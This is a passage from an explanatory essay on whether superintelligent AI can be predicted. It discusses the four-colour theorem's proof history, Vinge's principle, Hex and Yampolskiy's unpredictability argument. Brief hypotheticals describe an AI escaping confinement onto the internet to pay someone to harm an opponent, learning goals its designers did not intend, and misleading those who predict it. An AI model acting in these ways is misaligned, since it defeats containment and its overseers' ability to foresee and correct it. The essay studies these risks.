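Israeli and Goldenfeld's central claim is that some irreducible systems become predictable in this way, but their evidence is weaker than one might assume from the figure of 240. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it is almost uninformative: the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. *Prediction* therefore overstates the result when it describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable. The coarse-graining of rule 146 is more informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld did construct an automaton that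 is both irreducible and usefully predictable. It runs rules 110 and 128 side by side, and they predict it by ignoring rule 110.

That construction is artificial, but it shows that a system's exact behaviour can be irreducible while some facts about it are easy to predict. Whether those facts are the ones people care about depends on the system. An engineer who needs to know the air pressure in an office can ignore the individual molecules, but someone waiting for a program to print a password needs every character.

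### Surprising answers of one bit

Yampolskiy proposed letting a confined AI answer only "yes" or "no". Its answer could be very hard to predict but would still be one of two possible messages, so the unpredictability gives no reason to think that the output is unbounded.

Information theory distinguishes the size of a message from how surprising it is. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. If mathematicians are 99% confident that a conjecture is true, learning that it is false carries about 6.6 bits of surprise, even though the message is a single bit. If their confidence is justified, such surprises are rare. The average surprise over many such questions is then about 0.08 bits per answer, and for yes-or-no questions it can never exceed one bit.

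The one-bit limit no longer applies if the user also asks for a proof, because no computable function of a conjecture's length bounds the length of its proof in general. The size of an answer also doesn't limit its effects. For example, a single "no" can be enough to stop a company from buying its rival.

### Why a particular system might be predictable

Like the halting theorem, the no-shortcut argument shows that every sufficiently fast predictor fails on some program, but it doesn't show that any one program defeats every predictor. D allows P only a million steps, so a predictor allowed a hundred million steps can run D and see what it prints.

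These theorems therefore do not prove Mind Matters' claim that logic shows any superintelligent system would be unpredictable. A superintelligence could imitate D if it could see or calculate people's predictions about it and chose to contradict them. But its designers might keep the predictions secret, and it might have no reason to contradict them. Some of its outputs could also be as easy to predict as a calculator's answer to 2 + 2.

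A better reason to expect unpredictability is that people would want the system's answers to be correct. If it always answers a certain type of question correctly, anyone who can reliably predict its answers can also answer those questions correctly. If the time hierarchy theorem shows that every program for a problem must be slow, then every reliable method of predicting the answers must be slow too. Nobody has such a proof for most problems of practical interest. But people would mainly consult a superintelligence on questions they could not answer themselves, so they could not reliably predict its correct answers either.

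People trying to predict a superintelligence's output could run a copy of it on a faster computer, as someone might have done with Turing's Manchester program. But the copy would also be a superintelligence, so they would learn the output in advance only by having a second superintelligence produce it.

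## How was the four-colour theorem proved, and how much was foreseen?

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough for any map. His brother Frederick asked the mathematician Augustus De Morgan for a proof, but De Morgan had none. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found one in 1976, with extensive use of computers. Mathematicians left a good record of what they expected along the way, so the theorem is a useful test of how unpredictable the solution to a solvable problem can be.

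The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours. If they did, the slices of a pie would all be neighbours, and each would need its own colour.

De Morgan proved that five countries cannot all border one another. This doesn't prove the four-colour theorem, though many amateurs who have since rediscovered his argument thought it did. If a country is surrounded by a ring of five others, the ring needs three colours, because two colours can alternate only around an even number of countries, so the whole map needs four. Yet no four of its countries all border one another. De Morgan's argument doesn't rule out a map that similarly needs five colours without containing five countries that all border one another.

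### An instance of the halting problem

The four-colour problem is equivalent to asking whether a particular program ever halts. The program goes through all possible maps, starting with the smallest, and tries every way of colouring each one with four colours. It halts if it finds a map that no colouring works for. For n countries there are only finitely many arrangements of neighbours, and 4^n ways to colour each, so the program can finish checking any given map. It therefore halts if and only if the theorem is false.

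*The complexity of the four colour theorem* (Calude and Calude, 2010) gives a program of this kind in full. It has 221 instructions and takes up 3,489 bits, about as much as 436 characters of text. The program runs through numbers that encode maps. Each number represents a triangular grid of points, each labelled with its country. In a valid colouring, adjacent points have the same colour if they are in the same country and different colours if they are not.

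A shorter program may exist, since no general method can find the shortest one, but Calude and Calude conjecture that none fits in 2,048 bits. A program's length is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. In *Evaluating the Complexity of Mathematical Problems*, they needed only 738 bits for a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians from 1637 to 1995 to prove.

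Nobody could have proved the four-colour theorem by running such a program. Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple showed in 1968 that four colours suffice for every map of up to 40 countries, so the program would check all of those maps without halting. But as far as anyone knew then, it might have halted on a map of 41.

The halting theorem left open whether anyone could prove that this particular program runs forever. In a 1977 *Scientific American* article, Appel and Haken recall that, after Gödel's work, some mathematicians suspected that the four-colour conjecture could be neither proved nor disproved. In that case it would have been true, because if it were false, someone could disprove it by taking a map that needs five colours and trying every way to colour it with four.

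### Kempe's proof and Heawood's objection

The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It was wrong, but later proofs use most of its ideas. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so every map with fewer countries needs at most four. He then tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

Suppose that, among the maps that need more than four colours, one with the fewest countries contains a country X with three neighbours or fewer. Without X, the map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. The neighbours of X use at most three of them, which leaves one for X. The whole map then needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs more.

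If X has four neighbours, they may use all four colours. Say that they are red, blue, green and yellow, in order around X. Kempe's solution was to swap colours along what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain:

1. Start at the red neighbour and mark every country that can be reached from it by passing only through red and green countries.
2. If the marked countries do not include the green neighbour, swap red and green in all of them. The colouring is still valid, and the red neighbour is now green, so red is free for X.
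3. If they do include the green neighbour, a chain of red and green countries joins the two neighbours. Together with X, it forms a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other.
4. No chain of blue and yellow countries can cross that loop. So swapping blue and yellow, starting from the blue neighbour, leaves the yellow neighbour alone and frees blue for X.

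Kempe thought two swaps would free a colour for a country X with five neighbours. Suppose the neighbours are blue, red, yellow, red and green, in order. If no blue–yellow chain joins the first to the third, or no green–yellow chain joins the fifth to the third, one swap frees a colour. If both chains exist, the blue–yellow chain separates the second neighbour from the fifth, so Kempe swapped red and green starting from the second. The green–yellow chain separates the fourth neighbour from the first, so he also swapped red and blue starting from the fourth. The neighbours should then be blue, green, yellow, blue and green, which leaves red for X.

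Each swap works by itself, but the first turns some green countries red, which can break the green–yellow chain that was supposed to protect the first neighbour from the second swap. The first neighbour may then turn red.

Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the two swaps could not safely be combined in this way. He also used the argument to prove a weaker result, that five colours are always enough. With five colours, a country with five neighbours is a problem only if the neighbours all have different colours, and one swap then frees a colour, as in Kempe's four-neighbour case.

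### Why every map contains certain patterns

Kempe also had to prove that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. This follows from Leonhard Euler's formula C + M = B + 2, for a map with C countries (counting the outside as one), B borders and M points where borders meet. One can assume that exactly three countries meet at each such point, because adjusting a map to make this so only adds borders and cannot make the map easier to colour.

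Now give each country a number, which mathematicians call its charge. A country with k borders has a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon has 0 and a seven-sided country has −1. The total charge is the same for every map:

1. Three borders end at each meeting point, and each border has two ends, so 3M = 2B.
2. Adding up the number of borders of every country counts each border twice, which gives 2B. The total charge is therefore 6C − 2B.
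3. Putting M = 2B/3 into Euler's formula gives C = B/3 + 2, so 6C = 2B + 12.
4. The total charge is therefore (2B + 12) − 2B = 12.

On a football, for example, each of the 12 pentagons has a charge of 1 and each of the 20 hexagons has a charge of 0. The total charge is always positive, so at least one country must have a positive charge, which means it has at most five borders.

An unavoidable set is a list of local patterns such that every map of the kind considered contains at least one of them. Kempe's list consisted of a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, the last of these being the pentagon. A reducible configuration is a local pattern that cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. If every pattern in an unavoidable set is reducible, the theorem follows, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them and could not. Kempe's list failed only because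 he could not show that the pentagon was reducible. The remedy was to replace the pentagon with larger patterns.

Paul Wernicke took a first step in 1904. He proved that if every country has at least five neighbours, the map must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. The mathematician Robin Wilson, in his history of the problem, proves this by discharging, a method that Heinrich Heesch invented later. It consists of moving charge around without changing the total:

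1. Suppose that a map contains neither pattern. All the neighbours of every pentagon then have at least seven sides.
2. Let each pentagon give 1/5 of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours. The pentagons end up with zero, and the hexagons still have zero.
3. A seven-sided country starts with −1, so it needs six pentagons among its seven neighbours to become positive. Two of the six would have to be adjacent, which step 1 forbids.
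4. An eight-sided country starts with −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Larger countries fall even further short.
5. No country now has a positive charge, but the total is still 12. This is impossible, so the map must contain one of the patterns.

Charge moves only between nearby countries, so mathematicians can list every situation in which a country ends up positive without knowing the rest of the map. A finite list can therefore cover infinitely many maps. But nobody could show that Wernicke's two patterns were reducible, so others looked for better discharging rules and longer lists.

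### How a computer tests a pattern

In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Six countries surround the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour this ring. In 16 of them, the diamond can be coloured directly. Kempe swaps turn each of the other 15 into one of those 16. So any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map.

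Karl Dürre, who worked with Heesch, was running this test on a computer by 1965. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes current versions, in which the program first marks the ring colourings that extend directly. It then marks those from which some swap is certain to reach a marked colouring, and repeats this step until it finds nothing new. If it has marked every colouring, the pattern is reducible. If not, a different method may still work.

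This program always halts, because a ring has only finitely many colourings. The proof therefore replaces an endless search through maps with a finite number of tests that all halt. These tests can still take a long time. A ring of 11 countries has 7,381 essentially different colourings, a ring of 14 has 199,291, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million. On the computers of around 1970, each extra country in the ring multiplied the time by about four.

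### Heesch's forecast and its costs

Heesch seems to have been the first after Kempe to say publicly that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. In lectures in the late 1940s, he predicted that the configurations would not be especially large but there might be 10,000 of them. Haken, then a student, heard him say that he had already checked 500, at about one a day.

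Computers made the plan less hopeless, but not obviously practical. Heesch and Dürre estimated that testing all 10,000 patterns might take 50,000 hours. Haken expected rings of up to 18 countries, and Appel and Haken later calculated that an average 18-country ring would take over 100 hours to test. Testing a thousand of them would have taken more than 11 years, on a computer with more memory than any that existed then.

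In 1971, a much shorter proof briefly seemed possible. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had shown that the theorem would follow if one pattern, nicknamed the horseshoe, passed Dürre's test. Heesch recognised it as one that had already passed. Shimamoto asked for a new test anyway, and after 26 hours on the computer, the horseshoe failed.

Heesch was usually better at judging whether a pattern was reducible. According to Haken, he could tell by looking at it, with at least 80% accuracy. He had also noticed three features that seemed to prevent reducibility. Nobody had proved that they always did, but no pattern with any of them had ever turned out to be reducible.

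When Appel and Haken began working together in 1972, they doubted that they could prove the theorem without much faster computers, so they first checked whether a proof was feasible. Testing thousands of patterns would have taken as long as the proof itself, so they looked instead for Heesch's features, which a person can spot at a glance. This let them estimate the length of the list of patterns and the size of the rings before running the slow tests.

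They wrote a program that applied discharging rules and listed the resulting patterns. The first runs suggested that rings of up to 16 countries would be enough and that the same patterns came up often. It took them until autumn 1974 to prove that a version of their method must produce a finite list of patterns without the first two of Heesch's features. They then tried the method on maps with no adjacent pentagons and got a list of only 47 patterns. They carried on, guessing that the full problem would be 50 times as unwieldy.

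They later called this guess slightly optimistic. But it overestimated the number of patterns, since 50 × 47 is 2,350, more than they ended up with. Presumably they meant the total amount of work.

### The program that surprised its authors

Appel and Haken write that in early 1975 their program "began to surprise us". They had checked the output of earlier versions by hand and had always been able to predict how the analysis would go. Now the program was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies often much cleverer than the ones they would have tried. They compared it to a chess-playing machine and thought it was outdoing them in some intellectual parts of the task as well as the mechanical ones.

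This is good evidence for Turing's reply to Lovelace, since Appel and Haken had written the program and knew its rules. But by the end of 1975 the program needed structural changes that would have meant rewriting much of it, so they abandoned it and did the discharging for the final proof by hand. What they had learned from the program may still have influenced the proof, but in the published version the computers only carried out reducibility tests, which are routine.

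Working by hand also let them alter the rules to move charge elsewhere whenever a country with positive charge had no reducible pattern nearby. They made about 500 changes to their first attempt between January and June 1976. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries themselves and had computers test more than 2,000 patterns. If a test took too long (90 minutes on one machine, 30 on a faster one), they gave up on that pattern and found others to replace it. The largest ring they needed had 14 countries. The whole proof took 1,200 hours on three computers.

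Published accounts give different sizes for the list. Wilson explains that the July 1976 preprint had 1,936 patterns, but some appeared twice and others contained smaller patterns from the list. Removing the unnecessary ones left 1,482 in the version published in 1977, and Appel and Haken later reduced the number to 1,405. Wilson counts 487 discharging rules, while other mathematicians have said only that there were more than 300.

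The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that using computers had turned a proof into an experiment, as Calude (2001) reports in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*. Georges Gonthier has since written a formal proof that Coq can check.

### Shorter proofs and faster colouring

In 1993 four mathematicians tried to read Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and spent a year constructing their own. Their paper, *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994), uses the same general approach with 633 patterns and 32 discharging rules. It confirms another of Heesch's conjectures, that one can find a suitable pattern without looking beyond an overcharged country's neighbours and their neighbours. The first seven rules are somewhat systematic, but the mathematicians chose the others by trial and error.

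Their proof also gives a faster way to colour maps. The theorem guarantees that a four-colouring exists but doesn't provide one. A program can find one by looking for a reducible pattern, replacing it with something smaller, colouring the smaller map by the same method, and then restoring the pattern, using Kempe swaps where necessary. Each round takes time proportional to the number of countries, n, and removes at least one country, so the total time grows with n². Appel and Haken's method took time proportional to n⁴. At a million steps a second, and ignoring constant factors, a map of 1,000 countries takes one second with the newer method and over 11 days with the older one.

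Inoue and colleagues reduced this running time to n log n in 2026. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one reducible pattern per map, or one short loop of countries along which a program could divide the map and colour the parts separately. They guaranteed only one because discharging finds a pattern or loop only where charge is left over, and the total charge is 12 however large the map is. A map with a million countries could have just 12 pentagons, with hexagons, which carry no charge, everywhere else.

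The new proof shows that reducible patterns or short loops also occur in regions with no charge. Their number grows in proportion to n, and they do not touch one another. For this, Inoue and colleagues needed a list of 8,202 patterns, including one made up entirely of hexagons. They built the list by repeatedly running a program that output neighbourhoods containing none of the patterns so far, and adding new patterns until it output no more. Over 2^100 neighbourhoods were possible, so the program had to group them instead of checking each one.

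A program can now remove a fixed fraction of the map at once, colour what remains, and restore all the removed patterns together. One version makes random Kempe swaps across the whole map. Each round of swaps has some chance of helping any given pattern, so the number of rounds needed grows only with log n.

The guarantee has limited practical value. In the outline of the argument, a round of swaps has at least a 1 in 786,432 chance of helping a given pattern, and a pattern may need 25 helpful rounds in a row. The guaranteed chance of success is therefore only about 1 in 10^147, so the number of rounds could far exceed the 10^120 operations that Lloyd calculated for the observable universe. These are worst-case figures, and the real chances are probably much better.

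Knowing that a map has a four-colouring and that a program will find one quickly is not enough to infer which one the program will print. Any colouring that uses all four colours gives 24 correct versions just by exchanging the colours, and the map may have many others.

### What people got right

Many people predicted that the theorem was true. De Morgan believed it in the 1850s, and the evidence grew as mathematicians proved it for larger and larger maps. But in the 1960s Edward Moore still hoped to find a map that needed five colours, and he became very good at constructing maps without known reducible patterns.

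Experts were more divided about the method. In *The Four Color Theorem*, the computer scientist Lipton (2009) recalls that some thought it could not work even in principle, while others thought it could work in principle but not in practice. William Tutte, a leading authority on such problems, wrote in 1974 that people who used this approach were real optimists, and in 1976 he celebrated the proof in a poem.

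Lipton considers Appel and Haken's belief in the method one of their great achievements, but others believed in it too. Wilson describes three other researchers who were close to a proof in 1976. Frank Allaire, who was working with Ted Swart, had better reducibility tests than Appel and Haken and expected to finish within months. Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, seemed likely to finish within a year. People who knew the details of the work could therefore see a proof coming when well-informed outsiders could not.

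Forecasts of how much work the proof would take were much less accurate. Heesch expected roughly five to seven times as many patterns as Appel and Haken needed, and the estimate of 50,000 hours was about 40 times too high, partly because better discharging rules made large rings unnecessary. Appel and Haken thought that a new and unexpectedly powerful computer had saved them two years.

Nobody predicted the list of patterns, and the problem does not determine a single list. Appel and Haken proved the theorem with 1,482 patterns, and Robertson and colleagues proved it with 633. A mathematician in 1970 who knew every consequence of the axioms would not have known which list Appel and Haken would choose.

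This freedom of choice made the outcome easier to predict. Haken told Lipton that if one of the patterns turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find a replacement. He could therefore be confident of success without knowing the result of any particular test. Shimamoto's plan depended entirely on the horseshoe, so one wrong prediction ruined it.

The four-colour theorem supports the claim that a solution can surprise even the people working it out. It gives much less support to the idea that predicting the solution would have required equivalent work. Appel and Haken's surprise shows that they had not foreseen what their program would do, but not that nobody could have. Their program ran in a few hours on a 1970s computer, and its output was easy to check by hand.

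Before Appel and Haken proved the theorem, people also knew that no proof of this kind could use only small patterns. One of Moore's maps contains no reducible pattern with a ring of fewer than 12 countries, so any unavoidable set of reducible patterns must include at least one with a ring of 12 or more. Such a ring has at least 22,144 essentially different colourings. The map did not show which patterns the proof would need.

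## What can be predicted about a more intelligent agent?

Haken was confident that his proof would succeed long before he knew which patterns it would contain. Similarly, people may be fairly sure what outcome an agent more intelligent than themselves will reach, even when they cannot predict each step it will take.

### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a superhuman mind. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls this difficulty Vinge's Law: a character cannot be much smarter than its author, because the author would have to be that smart to know what the character would think.

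Vinge's principle extends this to anyone who makes predictions. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states it, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997:

1. Suppose you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
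2. You could then sit down against any opponent, work out what Deep Blue would play in your place, and play that.
3. You would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well. So they could not predict all its moves, even though they had written the program.

Arbital limits the principle to predictions made without a machine's help, since the programmers could have run a second copy of Deep Blue.

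### Confident of the result, unsure of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure of the outcome. As a chess program improves, a weaker player becomes less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak player can guess either man's next move only by choosing the best move they can find, so their guess doesn't depend on who is playing. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only their forecast of who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at each junction, but can be confident that it will reach the airport.

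This differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose a player called RandomBlue chooses each move at random, using an observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The observer is exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but should expect RandomBlue to play much worse. If the observer gives apparent blunders a combined 2% chance on each turn, RandomBlue has about a 55% chance of playing at least one over 40 moves, and it will probably be a real blunder. If Deep Blue plays one, it has probably calculated that the move is better than it looks. A surprising move should therefore make an opponent more hopeful against RandomBlue but more worried against Deep Blue.

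A commenter on LessWrong's *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way without being intelligent. Anyone can predict that roughly half of a thousand tosses will be heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. But the forecast for the thousand tosses follows from the probabilities for each toss. Combining an observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's moves in the same way would give a forecast for RandomBlue. To predict that Deep Blue will win, the observer also needs to know what it is trying to do and how good it is at doing it.

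Observers can misjudge how good a more intelligent agent is, even when they know its goal. The computer scientist Drew McDermott knew that Deep Blue would try to win, but after Kasparov beat an earlier version of it in 1996, he told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. He admitted his mistake a year later in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

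### Tic-tac-toe and rich domains

Vinge's principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because people can play it perfectly. Only 5,478 positions can arise, and a computer can find the result of perfect play from each one by starting with the finished games and working backwards. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move gives the opponent a win, and a draw otherwise. The empty board is a draw, so no intelligence can beat someone who plays perfectly.

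An onlooker who knows that a superintelligence will play tic-tac-toe perfectly still can't predict its opening move, because all nine lead to a draw if neither side makes a mistake afterwards.

A domain is rich relative to a given level of intelligence if it is too complicated for perfect play at that level. Tic-tac-toe may be rich for a small child but not for an adult. AISafety.info calls a domain rich if the possible strategies are too numerous or irregular for us to find the best ones, or if the known rules do not let us say for certain which outcomes are achievable. *Rich domain* requires both conditions. Chess is rich only under AISafety.info's definition, because its best strategies are beyond us but its rules leave no doubt about what a piece can do. Only the first condition matters for Vinge's principle, because it is what stops Deep Blue's programmers from playing as well as Deep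 Blue.

The second condition matters when an agent can act outside the game. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes chess as a mathematical structure from chess in the real world, where a player can also bribe or drug the opponent. The proof about tic-tac-toe covers only the mathematical game. Yudkowsky (2015) half-seriously raises the possibility in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI could get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, which the proof does not rule out.

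An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, since the novice knows that it will not knock over the pieces. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which people would not recognise a strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand running river water over its surfaces. But they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics behind it.

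An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than people, because it may try solutions that people do not consider. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. Nobody would call this program smarter than an engineer, but in the paper's example it made a clock circuit by turning transistors into a radio.

### Hex, where the winner is known but not the moves

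In the board game Hex, people can know the value of the game without knowing how to achieve it, whereas in tic-tac-toe they know both. The mathematician Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942, and John Nash rediscovered it a few years later. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, usually 11 by 11. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of their stones.

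The first player can always win. The proof, which Hamkins and Leonessi (2022), in *Infinite Hex is a draw*, sketch, goes roughly like this:

1. Hex cannot end in a draw. On a full board, take all the red cells connected to one of Red's sides. If they reach Red's other side, Red has won. If they don't, the blue cells along the edge of this region form a winning chain for Blue. Both players cannot win, because a chain joining Red's sides cuts Blue's sides off from each other.
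2. The game is finite, involves no chance and hides nothing, so one can in principle work backwards from the finished games, as in tic-tac-toe. Since there are no draws, one of the players must have a winning strategy.
3. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then steal the strategy. She puts her first stone anywhere, pretends that it isn't there, and replies to her opponent as the second player would, with the colours and sides swapped. If the strategy tells her to use a cell that she already occupies, she puts a stone anywhere else.
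4. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so she wins. But then both players have a winning strategy, which is impossible. So the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

The proof does not show the first player how to play, because the strategy she steals in step 3 does not exist and she cannot copy its moves. Hamkins and Leonessi illustrate their paper with a small game they played against each other, in which the player who moved first lost.

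According to *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, as of 2020 nobody knew a winning strategy for any Hex board larger than 10 by 10. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who can win from an arbitrary Hex position is at least as hard as any problem in NP. There may still be a simple way to win from an empty board, since Reisch's result is about arbitrary positions, but *Playing Games with Algorithms* lists finding one as an open problem.

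Mathematicians have also proved limits on how well anyone can play. In *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) prove that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee on a 5 by 5 board has seven stones, as Campbell conjectured in 2004. An earlier result by Stromquist implies that on the usual 11 by 11 board this chain has at least 13. So we know that a superintelligence that moves first cannot guarantee a win there with a chain of 12 stones, even though nobody can say where it should put its first stone.

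### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge's principle applies only to rich domains and to predictors without machines. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes a more sweeping claim. He says it is impossible to predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even for someone who knows its final goals. His proof is short:

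1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

At most, this shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Many individual decisions may be easy to predict. If a chess program can give checkmate in one move, a beginner who spots the mate can predict the result, and often the move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that a strong version of the chess engine Leela chose the same move as human players about 40% of the time, whether the humans were fairly weak (rated 1100) or strong amateurs (rated 1900). A weak player could therefore expect to predict about 40% of Leela's moves by always guessing the move they would make themselves. A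 random guess would be right only about 3% of the time, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves.

A player who had to predict a whole game would soon guess wrong. If each guess had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance of 40 correct guesses in a row would be about 1 in 8 × 10^15. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing.

Steps 2 and 3 also don't account for time. A reader of Arbital asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. They could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would take more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. Given that long for each move, they could play as well as Deep Blue, but few people would call them as good at chess. The proof therefore needs the condition that the person predicts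 the superintelligence's decisions in about the time it takes to make them.

### Ruling out decisions

Someone who knows an agent's goal can sometimes rule out decisions without predicting the one it will make. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate when observers can do this for an AI in a new setting. They assume that the AI maximises a known measure of success and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

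One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects how patients do, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. With treatment A, 20% of all patients both have healthy blood pressure and do well. With treatment B, 40% do. The AI then starts treating patients who also take a drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

The observations do not show how the other 60% would do with healthy blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might think A would work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for anywhere from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so observers cannot rule out either treatment.

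Now suppose that 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that the figures for doing well were 20% with A and 70% with B. The ranges would be 20–30% for A and 70–80% for B. Observers could then be certain that a competent AI would not choose A, though an AI that misunderstood the treatments might.

### If the goal is wrong or vague

An agent's competence makes predictions worse if people are wrong about its goal. Suppose a chess program's designers have accidentally trained it to lose as quickly as possible. Someone who thinks it is trying to win will predict a win, and the better the program is at losing, the more reliably that prediction will fail.

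In an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, for this reason, knowing an AI's goals cannot replace predicting its behaviour. They consider three things a goal might be. If it is a summary of how the system behaves, they say, using it to predict behaviour is circular. If the system learned it in training, it may differ from the goal its designers intended. If engineers built it in directly, people could rely on it, but nobody knows how to build goals into the systems most likely to reach human-level intelligence.

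The charge of circularity seems too strong, because a visitor who has seen a friend drive people to the airport many times can reasonably expect another successful trip. The real danger with learned goals is that past behaviour fits several goals that would lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. People assume it wants to solve mazes, but when it gets some red paint, it starts painting the floor.

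A goal can also be too vague to support a forecast. "Checkmate the opponent" describes a definite class of positions, but Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better", is vague enough that people could dispute whether it had been achieved in almost any future. Even when a goal is precise, the forecast covers only what the goal specifies. The visitor can predict that the car will reach the airport, but not whether the driver will run a red light on the way.

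Some predictions require little or no knowledge of an agent's goal. Physics rules out certain outcomes whatever the agent wants. Many goals also require the same resources, such as energy, so we can expect agents with very different goals to seek them. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom also suggested predicting the values of future superintelligences from their creators' values, but this works only if the creators succeed in passing those values on.

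### Does better prediction make an agent harder to predict?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that there is a paradox in trying to predict intelligent systems. Intelligence depends heavily on the ability to predict. As a system becomes more intelligent, it uses better methods of prediction, and so others find it harder to predict. If a much less intelligent system could easily predict it, they suggest, it could not be so intelligent after all. They try to make this precise with an argument about whether a simple algorithm could predict that an AI's behaviour will be safe:

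1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could run the algorithm on itself.
3. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts step 1. So no such algorithm exists.

They acknowledge that step 1 rests on intuition and that the argument does not rule out predictions that are merely probable. The argument also does not apply if the predictor is more complex than the system or if the system cannot run the predictor.

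A more basic problem is that one can know something about a decision without knowing what it will be. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves can be certain that its next move will be legal, provided the hardware works, but it still has to deliberate about which legal move to make. Similarly, a system could know that it will not do certain things and still have plenty to decide, so step 3 does not follow.

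Chess is also evidence against a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. *Aligning Superhuman AI* describes neural networks trained on millions of games between people of similar ability. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the network for players rated 1100 predicted more than half of their moves, while the far stronger Stockfish matched only about 35%. The gap was smaller for better players, because good human moves and good engine moves often coincide. So weak players are not always easy for a strong player to predict, and they can become easier to predict as they improve. Similarly, if two shops sell identical goods at different prices, a shopper who compares prices is more predictable than one who doesn't.

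The paradox is more convincing when an agent benefits from being unpredictable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that agents who expect a system to predict them may change their behaviour in response to the prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can tell which move the opponent predicts can choose a different one. But a player needs only a die to pick each option with a one-in-three chance, and no opponent can predict those picks with better odds.

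Intelligence makes an agent harder to predict mainly when its decisions depend on reasoning that the predictor cannot reproduce, or when the agent has the motive and skill to mislead the predictor. For example, a superintelligence negotiating against people might hide its next offer, but it could publish a timetable if it were running a railway for them.

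## Can anyone guarantee in advance that outputs stay within limits?

An engineer who cannot predict a system's next output may still be able to prove something about all of its outputs, such as that a chess program never makes an illegal move. With a superintelligence, people would most like to prove that no output will cause harm. Some researchers argue from the halting theorem that this is impossible. They are right that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm, but people only need to check the programs they build.

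### Rice's theorem

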